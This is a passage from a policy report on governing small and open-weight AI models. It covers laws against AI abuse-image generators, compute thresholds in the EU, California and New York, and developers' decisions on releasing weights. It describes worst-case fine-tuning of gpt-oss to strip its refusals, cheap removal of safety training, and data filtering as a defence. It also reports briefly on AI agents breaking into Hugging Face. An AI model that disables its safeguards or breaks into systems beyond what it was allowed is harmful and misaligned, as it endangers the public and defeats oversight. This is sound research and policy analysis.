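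More recent counts are higher. In its factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, the British Home Office reports that the IWF assessed more than 15,000 AI-generated images and videos in 2024 and 2025. The 2025 total included 3,443 criminal videos, an increase of 26,385%, which implies that there were 13 in 2024. The IWF announced in October 2026 that it had found more images in the first half of the year than in all of 2025. *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) puts the totals at 6,310 for the first half of 2026 and 4,512 for 2025. These counts include only images that analysts found and assessed, so they depend partly on where the charity looked and what the public reported. They also don't separate images made with models on home computers from those made with online services.

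The companies behind Stable Diffusion tried to fix the problem at the training stage, but by then people already had the older version. For version 2.0, released in November 2022, Stability AI filtered sexual images out of the training data. Many users complained about the results and stayed with version 1.5, which the New York company Runway had published a month earlier. In December 2023, researchers at Stanford University reported that LAION-5B, a public list of image links that both companies had used for training data, linked to more than 3,200 suspected abuse images. Outside organisations confirmed about a thousand of them. LAION, the German non-profit that maintained the list, took it offline. Runway removed version 1.5 from Hugging Face in August 2024 without explanation, and other users uploaded copies of the same file.

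Sites that host models publish few figures on the abuse models they remove. The best-documented removals concern a broader group, models that imitate real people. Researchers at the Oxford Internet Institute counted nearly 35,000 of these available for public download, mostly on the site Civitai. The models had been downloaded almost 15 million times since late 2022. Civitai banned all such models in May 2025 under pressure from its payment processors. Within weeks, users had uploaded more than 5,000 of the banned models to Hugging Face.

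Removing a model from a popular site still has some value because it makes the model harder to find, particularly for a curious person outside offenders' networks. But the Home Office factsheet describes an anonymous web page with links to models that imitated 128 named victims of abuse, and says that offenders sell such models to one another at a considerable profit. The page's operator is unlikely to respond to a complaint, so the hosting company or the police would have to remove it.

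### The British offence of possessing an image generator

When the Home Office published its factsheet in May 2026, British law already prohibited making, possessing or sharing sexual images of children, including those made with AI, but not possessing a model built to produce them. Section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes that an offence in England and Wales, and the factsheet says the offence will also apply in Scotland and Northern Ireland.

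The offence covers making, adapting, possessing, supplying or offering to supply a "thing" for use in creating abuse images. The Act defines a thing to include a program, a service and "information in electronic form", which covers a file of model weights and an add-on for a larger model. The maximum penalty is five years in prison. Anyone sentenced to at least twelve months also goes on the sex offenders' register.

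A file is illegal only if it was "made or adapted for use for creating, or facilitating the creation of" such images. An ordinary image generator can be misused but was not built for that purpose, and the Home Office confirms that the offence is not aimed at AI developers. An accused person has a defence if they prove that they did not know what the file was and had no reason to suspect it, or that someone sent it to them unasked and they did not keep it for an unreasonable time. A website operator that stores a user's file commits no offence if it did not know what the file was and removes it promptly after finding out. This gives hosts a strong reason to act on complaints, but not to search for such files.

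The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* received royal assent on 29 April 2026, but its commencement rules require a minister to bring most of it into force through separate regulations. DWF, a law firm, reports in *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) that only a first group of provisions took effect on 29 June. The official text still marked section 72 as not in force in late July, so nobody could have been prosecuted under it by then. In November the Ministry of Justice announced that four more sections were in force, but Powell's *MOJ circular* does not list section 72 among them.

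Prosecutors have relied on older laws against the images themselves. In October 2024 a court in Bolton sentenced a man to 18 years for offences that included using AI software to turn photographs of real children into abuse images, which he sold. Police caught him after he offered to make one for an undercover officer.

The existing law also obstructed people who wanted to prevent the abuse. The IWF (2025) pointed out that a developer who tested whether a model could produce these images risked committing a crime if it did. *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* sets out the British government's response, which was to let ministers designate AI developers and charities as authorised testers. Security researchers had raised much the same objection to the Wassenaar rules. In that case, governments exempted all reporting of flaws because the people who did it were too numerous and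 scattered to list.

The European Union has gone further than Britain in one respect. Since 2 December 2026, its AI Act has prohibited companies from placing an AI system on the European market without adequate technical safeguards against abuse images and sexual images of people who have not consented. The ban therefore applies to general-purpose systems as well as purpose-built ones. Kitson (2026), in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, reports fines of up to €35 million or 7% of annual turnover. Fines that large should influence an established company, but they are less likely to deter someone who shares a modified model under a pseudonym, because the authorities would first have to identify that person.

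### What an American search found on a laptop

The United States has prosecuted Steven Anderegg, a software engineer in Wisconsin, over images he allegedly made on his own laptop. LAW.co's *United States v. Steven Anderegg* (2026) reproduces the appeals court's opinion, which gives the government's account. In October 2023 Instagram's owner, Meta, reported that a user had sent apparently AI-generated abuse images to a minor. Police traced the account to Anderegg and searched his home. The government alleges that he had installed Stable Diffusion on the laptop and added components that extended what it could depict. According to a court filing cited by The Independent, his devices held more than 13,000 AI-generated images, many of them depicting abuse.

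The trial judge dismissed one of the four charges, for possessing the images at home, and the government appealed. On 25 August 2026 the appeals court upheld the dismissal, relying on two Supreme Court decisions. In *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969) the justices held that the state cannot punish someone merely for having obscene material at home, and in *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002) they rejected the government's main reasons for banning abuse images made without real children. The government had conceded that Anderegg's images depicted no actual child. The other three charges, for producing the images, distributing them and sending them to a minor, remain.

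The decision binds federal courts in only three states. *Judges rule AI child abuse images are protected in your own home* (Kantra, 2026) reports that two of the three judges asked the Supreme Court to reconsider the 2002 precedent. They noted that some image generators may have been trained on photographs of real abuse, which would undermine the premise that nobody was harmed. According to *Why A US Ruling On AI Child Abuse Images Would Not Survive* (Gullon-Scott, 2026), Britain has no comparable constitutional protection for what people keep at home.

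The case concerned pictures, so the court did not need to decide whether Congress could ban possession of the model that made them. An American equivalent of the British offence would depend on the answer. According to the opinion, police had a warrant to search the laptop because the user sent the model's output to someone else through a company that checked messages and reported what it found. Nobody had detected Stable Diffusion running on the laptop.

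### Whether the same methods would work on a general-purpose model

Purpose is the hardest of these features to identify in a general-purpose model. Investigators can often recognise an abuse-image model from the pictures used to train it, the description posted with it or the images it produces. A language model that is good at finding software flaws is the same file whether its owner repairs programs or attacks them. Wording like that of the British offence would not cover it, because its developer made it for general use. By late 2026 some governments were considering bans on dangerous general-purpose weights. Such bans would have to define an illegal file by its measured ability rather than its purpose.

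Britain had already faced this difficulty with hacking tools. Since 2008, supplying one has been a crime if the supplier intends it to be used for a computer offence or believes that it is likely to be. Obtaining one is a crime only if the person intends to commit such an offence with it, help someone else do so, or pass it on for that purpose. A similar law could be used against a seller who retrains a model on stolen passwords and ransomware code and advertises it to criminals, but it would do little about a powerful open-weight model that a respectable company had published for programmers.

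The number of legitimate users also matters. Very few organisations need a working abuse-image generator, so ministers can exempt them by name. But almost any business that writes software could have a good reason to use a capable model to look for flaws in its code, so a ban with a short list of exceptions would repeat the mistake of the first Wassenaar rules.

Hosts could remove a dangerous language model as easily as an abuse-image model if they agreed that it was dangerous. They readily agree about abuse images, which are illegal in many countries and unwanted by any reputable site. But many people are likely to have downloaded a popular general-purpose model for ordinary work before anyone demonstrates what it can do. They would have no reason to delete their copies and would break no law by sharing them again.

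Taking down control servers would still help against someone who planned a break-in with a model on a laptop, because the attacker usually needs a server to direct the compromised machines. Police and hosting companies could find and disconnect that server whether a person or a model had written the attack code. However, the model would remain available for later attacks.

Seized devices would provide weaker evidence too. British border officers have tested software that takes about 15 seconds to compare the files on a phone or laptop with a police database of known abuse images. The Home Office says 70% of the 44 devices examined with their owners' consent yielded useful intelligence. Officers could in principle search for known abuse models in the same way, although a modified copy would not match the original exactly. Tracking modified language models is harder still. But officers would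 learn almost nothing about a laptop's owner from finding a widely used language model on it. They would need saved conversations or stolen data to show what the person had done with the model.

Investigators would also need a reason to search. In both the Wisconsin and Bolton cases, the investigation began when the offender sent or offered images to another person. Someone who breaks into a company's network may go unnoticed until the data has been stolen.

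## Compute thresholds in law since 2023

Most laws on advanced AI since 2023 have started from training compute because a general-purpose model's purpose and abilities are hard to define in law. Training compute is the total arithmetic used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). A developer whose model exceeds a set threshold must, for instance, test it or publish a safety plan. In December 2026 the threshold was 10²⁵ FLOP in the European Union and 10²⁶ in California. Training a capable model that fits on a laptop can take less compute than either threshold.

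### Why lawmakers chose training compute

Developers have to reserve chips and electricity for a large training run well in advance, so they know roughly how much compute a model will take before there is a model to test for dangerous abilities. A large run is also hard to hide because it leaves a trail of chip orders, cloud contracts and power bills. For example, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would occupy 100,000 Nvidia H100 data-centre chips for about a month, assuming a reasonable figure of about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second for each chip.

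Compute also correlates loosely with ability, since models have generally improved as developers used more of it to train them. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, calls compute a useful proxy for what a model can do.

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024), the best-known defence of these thresholds, argues that high training compute should prompt a developer to notify the regulator, then evaluate the model and assess its risks. The results can inform the choice of safeguards, which compute alone shouldn't decide. Used this way, a threshold that covers a safe model does little harm, because the developer only has to do some paperwork and testing. Missing a dangerous model is much worse, because nobody is then required to test it.

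### The thresholds and their status in December 2026

| Law | Threshold | Main duties | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023) | 10²⁶ FLOP | Report training plans, security and test results to the government | Rescinded January 2025 |
| EU AI Act (2024) | 10²⁵ FLOP | Evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, secure the weights | In force |
| California SB 1047 (2024) | 10²⁶ FLOP and $100 million in training compute | Safety plan, reasonable care to avoid critical harms | Vetoed September 2024 |
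| California SB 53 (2025) | 10²⁶ FLOP, with more duties above $500 million in revenue | Publish a transparency report and, for large developers, a safety framework | In force |
| New York RAISE Act (2025) | 10²⁶ FLOP | Publish safety protocols, report incidents | Signed December 2025, effective January 2027 |

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set the first of these thresholds, at 10²⁶ FLOP. It set a lower one, 10²³ FLOP, for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, because a narrow model might be dangerous at a thousandth of the compute. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025, as Özcan and colleagues record. Days earlier, the outgoing administration had issued an export rule, the AI Diffusion Framework, which also used 10²⁶ FLOP as its threshold for "controlled" models. The rule exempted published weights, so it would not have restricted downloadable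 models. The Commerce Department abandoned the rule in May 2025.

California's SB 1047 would have gone further than any American law that followed. Its two main provisions, according to *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), would have required developers to submit plans for testing and reducing the risk of "critical harms" (mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage) and to take reasonable care to prevent them. The state's attorney general could have sued for damages. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that eight of California's members of Congress took the unusual step of intervening over the bill. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, partly because it covered only the largest and most expensive models when smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous.

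SB 53, which he signed a year later, on 29 September 2025, kept the threshold of 10²⁶ but dropped most of the duties. It requires every developer that passes the threshold to publish a report when it deploys a new frontier model. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, which the law defines as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. According to an analysis for the California Assembly, the bill only requires developers to explain whether and how they manage the risks, and sets no standards for these documents.

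SB 53's first serious test came in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. State officials said the attack did not meet the law's threshold for reporting an incident, according to Pho. In August OpenAI, which had opposed the law, asked California to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). By November the governor's office had announced the state's next steps towards mandatory safety standards and oversight in a press release, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

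New York's governor signed the RAISE Act after the legislature agreed to bring it closer to California's law. Illinois has since enacted its own law, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three states' laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Congress has passed nothing comparable. Anthropic drafted a federal bill, leaked in October 2026, that would set the threshold at 10²⁵. In Mowshowitz (2026), *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, the company's head of federal affairs explains that it had shared the text with a few congressional offices that wanted to see its policy proposals as a bill.

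The European Union's AI Act has the lowest general threshold in force and the heaviest duties. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses a "systemic risk". The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold or learning that it will, and can argue that its model is an exception. These duties have applied to new models since August 2025. The Commission has been able to fine developers since August 2026, by up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

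### How much compute a laptop model takes

A simple formula gives a good estimate of training compute:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is the compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens, or fragments of text, used to train the model. To predict the next token, the computer performs about two operations for each parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Working backwards through the model to calculate how each parameter should change takes about four more, for a total of about six operations per parameter for every token.

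A model with 28 billion parameters fits on a laptop after quantization. Suppose its developer trains it on 36 trillion tokens, the amount Alibaba reported for its Qwen3 models in 2025.

6 × (28 × 10⁹) × (36 × 10¹²) ≈ 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP

This is about 60% of the European threshold and 6% of the Californian one. To reach 10²⁵ FLOP, the developer would need about 60 trillion tokens:

10²⁵ ÷ (6 × 28 × 10⁹) ≈ 60 × 10¹²

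To reach 10²⁶ operations, the model would need about 600 trillion training tokens. A developer could therefore use 50% more data than Alibaba did and still have no duties under any of the systemic-risk or frontier thresholds in the table.

The training is far beyond a private person's means. At the chip speed assumed above, it would occupy 2,000 data-centre chips for nearly three months and cost about $8 million at a rental price of $2 per chip-hour. A government could find many such runs by setting a lower threshold, but training compute doesn't separate models that run at home from models that don't. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model, which has 671 billion parameters, on 14.8 trillion tokens. V3 uses only about 37 billion parameters for each token, and only those count in the formula, so its training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is roughly half the figure for the laptop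 model, although V3 needs more than 300 GB of memory even at four bits per parameter.

A lower threshold would also cover many ordinary models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028. It also considers a moving threshold that would cover any model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far. This would keep the number of regulated models fairly steady, at around 15 a year, but the threshold would rise with each new largest run, leaving laptop models further below it.

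### Ways to gain ability without passing the threshold

*Distillation* lets a small model benefit from someone else's training compute. The European Commission tried to account for some of this in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The compute a developer uses to generate synthetic data for training a model counts towards that model's total, but the compute behind synthetic data that is already publicly available does not.

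Even so, generating the data adds little compute. Producing a token takes about two operations per parameter, because there is no backward step. If a teacher model uses 100 billion parameters for each token, generating a trillion tokens of training material takes 2 × 10²³ FLOP, about 3% of the laptop model's total. Training the teacher took much more compute, which is left out when only the data generation is counted.

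The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 separately covered any model distilled from a frontier model if the distilled model's compute cost more than $5 million. At $2 per chip-hour, $5 million buys about 3.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so the clause could have covered a model small enough to run on a laptop if it was trained from scratch on a frontier model's outputs. It would not have covered an existing open-weight model that someone briefly trained on those outputs.

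Legislators also wrote their thresholds when *post-training* took up little of the compute used to train a model. In this later stage, developers improve the model's behaviour and skills, often by reinforcement learning, which rewards it for good answers. According to Ball and Ramakrishnan, the usual assumption was once that about 99% of training compute went to the first stage, in which the model learns to predict text. By 2025, observers put post-training at 10 to 20% of the total and expected its share to grow.

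The laws count post-training compute. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) notes that SB 53 includes fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications in its threshold of 10²⁶ operations. But an operation spent on reinforcement learning can improve a model's coding or mathematics much more than one spent on training it on more text. If post-training made up a fifth of the laptop model's total compute, the total would rise to about 7.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, still below the European threshold.

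*Compute at the time of use* isn't included in these totals. In September 2024, the month of Newsom's veto, OpenAI released o1, a model that works through a problem at length before answering and performs better when it has more time. OpenAI also released a smaller version, o1-mini, which Ball and Ramakrishnan say could beat many leading models at coding and mathematics but almost certainly fell below SB 1047's threshold. Other developers soon adopted the method. People can also use it at home, although a laptop is slow. A graphics card that produces 30 tokens a second generates about 2.6 million in a day, and its owner can leave it running overnight on one difficult problem. No law could count that compute at the training stage, because it depends on what the user does later.

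Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies another developer's general-purpose model takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. For the laptop model, a third is about 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Training it further on 100 million tokens, a substantial collection of text for one specialised subject, takes about 1.7 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, or about 120,000 times less. The Commission acknowledged that few modifications would meet this threshold.

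Even a small change can undo a model's safety training, however. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, cite an experiment in which researchers did this to a 70-billion-parameter model for less than $200. They argue that a safety evaluation of a published model is therefore weak evidence of how safe other people's modified versions are. The European rule spares hobbyists and small businesses regulation they could not cope with, and it places the whole burden on the original developer. If that developer used less than 10²⁵ FLOP to train the model, nobody is responsible for systemic risk.

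### What Europe requires of a small open-weight model

The laptop model is still subject to some European law. The guidelines generally treat a model as general-purpose if it took more than 10²³ FLOP to train and can generate text, speech, images or video. Any developer of such a model must write technical documentation, give information to businesses that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

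The open-source exemption removes the first two of these duties. To qualify, a developer must publish the weights along with information about the model's architecture and use, under a licence that lets anyone use, change and share it. A licence that forbids commercial use or excludes companies with many users doesn't qualify, and neither does a model the developer charges for. Alibaba released the Qwen3 weights under the Apache licence, which meets the terms. A company that publishes a 28-billion-parameter model this way must respect copyright and summarise its data, but these rules don't require it to find out whether the model can help someone build a weapon.

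The exemption ends if a model is classified as posing a systemic risk. The Commission can classify a model this way even if it was trained with less than 10²⁵ FLOP, either on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of independent scientists. It can consider the model's size, training data, test results, number of users and how independently the model can act. This is the only power in these laws that could impose safety duties on a small model because of what it can do.

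But the power is poorly suited to enforcing a fixed red line, because the AI Act defines "high-impact capabilities" as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, and the Commission must find that the smaller model has equivalent capabilities or impact. A model that runs on a laptop might cross the red line while remaining well behind the best closed models, and the Commission would then have to base its case on the model's impact.

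The Commission would usually learn what an open-weight model can do only after its release, when people already had copies. The AI Act allows it to order a developer to withdraw or recall a model, but that would stop only the official downloads. Özcan and colleagues report that the voluntary code of practice accompanying the Act therefore encourages developers of open-weight models to put safeguards in place before release, document the model clearly and warn the businesses that build on it.

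### Whether compute is still a useful proxy

The computer scientist Sara Hooker argued in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the thresholds were short-sighted and likely to fail. In her view, the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, and governments had offered no good evidence for choosing 10²⁵ or 10²⁶. She pointed out that the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3 outperformed Falcon 180B, an Abu Dhabi model released the year before with more than 20 times as many parameters. By the formula above, the smaller model also took about a fifth of the compute to train, 7 × 10²³ FLOP against 3.8 × 10²⁴. Hooker recommended that governments adjust any threshold as models change and combine compute with other measures of risk.

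Heim and Koessler accept much of this, and they also want regulators to update the thresholds and add other measures. They disagree with Hooker mainly about how useful a crude filter is in the meantime. It is quite useful for the largest new models, which are the most likely to have unprecedented abilities and whose developers can afford the tests. Hooker's objection is much stronger for small models. They seldom have the newest abilities, but they can acquire dangerous ones that larger models had earlier, and a fixed compute threshold will miss these models.

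On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most of the Claude models the company released that year had used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, in many cases considerably less. These included some models that advanced the frontier. Until then, defenders of compute thresholds could assume that the leading closed models were comfortably above that level. The figure includes post-training, according to a clarification from Anthropic's Sam McCandlish reported in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). A reply to that post points out that the statement does not rule out that the largest models, Mythos and Fable, used more.

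Under California's SB 53, a model trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP isn't a frontier model, so releasing it doesn't trigger the transparency report. By Anthropic's own account, most of its 2026 releases fell outside this definition, though it publishes safety reports on its models anyway. A threshold that misses some of the world's most capable closed models is unlikely to cover a laptop model trained with a small fraction of their compute.

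The disclosure also affects the argument over Anthropic's draft bill. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, had warned that a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley. On 30 November he said it was about 100 times below the compute of the leading models, which EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* gives as roughly 10²⁷. Four days later, Kaplan wrote that public estimates for Claude were typically too high. For any Claude model below 10²⁶, the gap is less than tenfold. Sacks may still be right about start-ups, since the number of models above 10²⁵ keeps growing, but the threshold is closer to some leading models than he suggested.

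Kaplan was responding to a proposal from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, to use pretraining loss instead, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Pachocki suggested that companies agree on limits based on loss and other measurements, and not pass each one until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. For a small model, loss has one advantage over compute, because it measures the result of training and so reflects improvements in data or method. However, Kaplan notes that it does not account for reinforcement learning, the stage that teaches a model to write code and solve scientific problems. A small model with an unremarkable loss could still become good at finding software flaws.

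California's technology department must recommend any changes to the state's definition by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14* sets out what the department must consider, including whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them, how simple the test is and whether outsiders can check it. All three favour a compute threshold over a test of dangerous abilities, which is complicated and cannot be run until there is a model to test.

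### Regulating large developers instead

Ball and Ramakrishnan would have regulation depend on the characteristics of the company. Their illustrative law covers any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on research and development for advanced general-purpose AI. It could impose duties on everything the company does, including how it protects secret training methods, screens employees and uses models internally.

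Much of their case rests on the difficulty of defining training compute precisely. Training runs often fail and restart from a saved copy, and lawmakers have to decide whether the repeated work counts twice. They also have to decide how to treat experiments that added nothing to the model, and models that keep learning after release. If a developer trains a small model using a more efficient design that a large model discovered, the large model's compute might count as well. States could answer these questions differently, and companies could arrange their training to stay just below the threshold. Annual spending is easier for legislators to follow and changes less from one model to the next. A company could try to split its spending among subsidiaries, but courts and regulators have long experience with that tactic in banking and labour law.

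Michigan's House Bill 4668 has no compute threshold, according to Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow*. It would cover any developer that spent at least $100 million in the past year and at least $5 million on a single model. The laptop model, at about $8 million, would meet the $5 million threshold.

This approach deals better with small models from large companies. A company that trains huge closed models and also publishes a 28-billion-parameter one would have to account for both, and it couldn't avoid its duties by making the published model more efficient. The approach would not cover a small firm that distils or retrains someone else's model. An American state would also find it hard to enforce duties on a foreign developer with no business there, even though the state's residents could download the model.

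Ball and Ramakrishnan raise this objection themselves. They write that if models well behind the frontier could help many people make biological weapons, rules for the largest companies would still be necessary but might not be enough. They "do not have any very good answer" on how to regulate those other models. They say governments might consider strict limits on possessing and using them, but warn that such limits would threaten personal liberty and doubt that they would work without close international cooperation. They most confidently support massive spending to protect critical infrastructure from attackers who use AI, which would probably mean giving the defenders the most capable models.

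## How developers decide whether to release weights, from GPT-2 to DeepSeek's 2026 policy

The laws with compute thresholds mostly let developers decide whether to publish a model's weights. Since 2019, developers have usually decided by comparing what people could do with the new model to what they can already do without it. This is sensible for a single release, but the comparison seldom accounts for how many people own a computer that can run the model, and it becomes more permissive whenever someone publishes a stronger model.

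### GPT-2 and the first staged release

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a piece of writing for several paragraphs, but withheld the full version. The company worried that people would use it to produce spam, abuse and false news in bulk. It released the smallest version (124 million parameters) immediately, larger ones in May and August, and the full model (1.5 billion parameters) on 5 November. Between releases OpenAI looked for signs of misuse and let a few universities study the unreleased versions.

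OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages, from the smallest version to the largest, because the larger versions wrote more convincingly. Hardware was a minor consideration, since even the full model needs only about 3 GB at 16 bits per parameter, which many home computers of the time could hold.

During the nine months, researchers at Cornell University found that readers gave the full model's writing a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, barely above the 6.72 they gave the next-largest version. A group at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could retrain the model to write propaganda. OpenAI reported in November that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. By then the delay was doing very little to limit access, because Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two computer scientists from Brown University, had published a replica of the full model in August. Training it took roughly $50,000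 of cloud computing.

### The marginal-risk test

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues proposed a more systematic way to make this decision in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). They argued for counting only an open-weight model's marginal risk, meaning the danger it adds beyond what people could already do with closed models, search engines and other tools. Google later wrote this idea into its safety framework.

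Their test has six steps. An analyst first names a specific threat, such as a criminal using a model to find flaws in software. In the next two steps, the analyst assesses how easily the criminal could find flaws if there were no open-weight models, and how well existing defences would work in that case. The analyst then looks for evidence that an open-weight model makes the attack easier or cheaper, and asks how hard it would be to defend against the added danger. The last step is to state the assumptions and uncertainties, so that people who disagree can see where they differ.

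Kapoor and colleagues applied the test to earlier studies of misuse, on subjects from phishing to biological weapons, and concluded that the research was too limited to establish the marginal risk. They also assessed two cases themselves. They judged the marginal risk low for automated searches for software flaws, partly because defenders could use the same models. They considered the risk from fake sexual images of real people considerable and saw few good defences against it.

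The judgement on software flaws dates from early 2024, before any model could do what OpenAI's Astra did in 2026. The test still works on newer models, but someone has to repeat it for each one. Its result also depends heavily on what the model is compared with. A fair comparison with a closed model has to include safeguards as well as skill, because the closed model's developer can refuse requests and ban accounts. If only skill is compared, an open-weight model appears to add little risk when a closed model is equally capable.

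The US government adopted much of this reasoning in July 2024. President Biden's executive order had asked the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, whether to restrict powerful models with public weights. In *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, NTIA found too little evidence to justify restrictions at that time or to rule them out permanently. It recommended that the government collect evidence on the risks, evaluate it against agreed indicators and keep the ability to act if the risks grew. The government would also monitor the most capable closed models for early signs of what open-weight models might do later.

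NTIA also warned that the existence of one unsafe model did not make it wise to publish another. Its advice was otherwise hard to apply to small models. The executive order's definition covered only models with at least tens of billions of parameters, which left out many that people ran at home. Monitoring is also a weaker policy for weights than for most products, because the government can't recall a released model if monitoring finds evidence of harm.

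### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

OpenAI published weights for a large language model again in August 2025, when it released two versions of gpt-oss. The larger has about 120 billion parameters. OpenAI built the smaller one, with about 20 billion, for consumer machines with 16 GB of memory.

Before the release, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, tried to find out how dangerous the model could become if an attacker modified it. Other developers had usually reported how often their open-weight models refused harmful requests. Wallace and colleagues considered this inadequate because it tests the model as released, and a determined attacker would modify it first. They assumed the attacker had technical skill, specialist data and more than a million dollars' worth of computing time, but could not train a comparable model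 from scratch. As that attacker would, they modified the 120-billion-parameter version to stop refusing requests and made it as capable as they could in biology and cybersecurity. They did not publish the modified weights.

They compared the result with three open-weight models from China (DeepSeek's R1-0528, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking) and with a non-refusing version of o3, one of OpenAI's own closed models.

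The altered gpt-oss refused almost no requests and kept its general abilities. In biology, it beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four tests and did worse on the others. It answered written questions very well but fell short of human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, ran four further tests, on which the altered model scored on average about the same as o3 and three to five points higher than R1 with web access. In cybersecurity, it was weaker than o3. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add a small amount of biological capability to what was already public, and the results contributed to OpenAI's decision to go ahead.

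The comparison with o3 served as a check against a fixed limit, OpenAI's High threshold, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help to create known threats. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below that threshold, so a weaker model was presumably below it too. A comparison with ChatGPT Agent, a newer system that OpenAI was already treating as High in biology, would have shown much less about whether the model was below the threshold.

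The comparison with the Chinese models measured marginal risk, and it probably overstated the risk from gpt-oss because the researchers had trained only their own model to do harm. They were comparing its worst case with its rivals' ordinary behaviour. Publicly available models were also improving during the study. Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out too late for SecureBio's tests, and both strengthened the case that gpt-oss added little risk.

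Wallace and colleagues concentrated on the larger version because it was more capable. That is a reasonable way to put an upper limit on what the 20-billion-parameter version can do, but not to estimate how many people can use it. The larger version needs about 60 GB of memory, which only a few expensive laptops have. The attacker's million-dollar budget is only partly reassuring, since one group could pay for the training and then share the altered file with anyone. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) found thousands of open-weight text models that users had altered specifically to disable their safeguards. They also noted that people were downloading the 120-billion-parameter gpt-oss more than three million times a month.

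### Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the weights

If anyone can remove a model's refusals, a developer who still wants to release its weights has to make sure that the model has little dangerous knowledge. The most direct method is to filter that knowledge out of the training data. This suits small models well because the knowledge stays missing no matter which computer runs them.

OpenAI tried a mild version of this with gpt-oss, filtering out some hazardous material and roughly halving the text in several biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues compared the model with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been cut this way. The two did about equally well on biology tests, so the cut had made no clear difference.

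O'Brien and colleagues at EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and other organisations got a much better result in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data from which they had filtered text related to biological threats. They used a list of suspicious terms to flag documents, then a second program to select which of these to remove. The filtered models did far worse than the others on tests of this subject and about as well on unrelated tests. The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the models on up to 300 million tokens of relevant text. The filtered models resisted this retraining more than ten times as well as models protected by earlier methods that are applied after training.

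Filtering took less than 1% of the computing used to train the models. According to Casper and colleagues, it also removed many harmless documents, which might matter more to a company that wanted to sell its model to biologists.

These models were small by the standards of 2026. Each trained on about 550 billion tokens, which by the usual formula took about 2.3 × 10²² FLOP. A 28-billion-parameter model trained on 36 trillion tokens takes about 260 times as much compute. Casper and colleagues say it is unclear whether larger models, which learn more from each example, need more thorough filtering. Computing costs would not deter anyone from repeating the attempt to restore the knowledge, because training on 300 million tokens would take a single data-centre chip less than nine hours. Collecting that much relevant text is presumably harder.

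O'Brien and colleagues also found that a filtered model could use dangerous information included in the prompt. A person with the right documents, or a model with a search tool, can therefore get around part of the protection. A filtered model would still be less useful to a novice who doesn't know which documents to look for, and most biological thresholds concern novices.

Cybersecurity is a harder case for filtering. Casper and colleagues infer from existing studies that filtering works best when it removes a whole scientific field, and poorly for general tendencies such as toxic language or for very narrow topics. They leave open whether it can limit abilities closely tied to useful ones, and give cyber attack and defence as an example. A model learns to find software flaws largely from ordinary programming, so filtering out everything relevant would probably produce a bad programming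 assistant.

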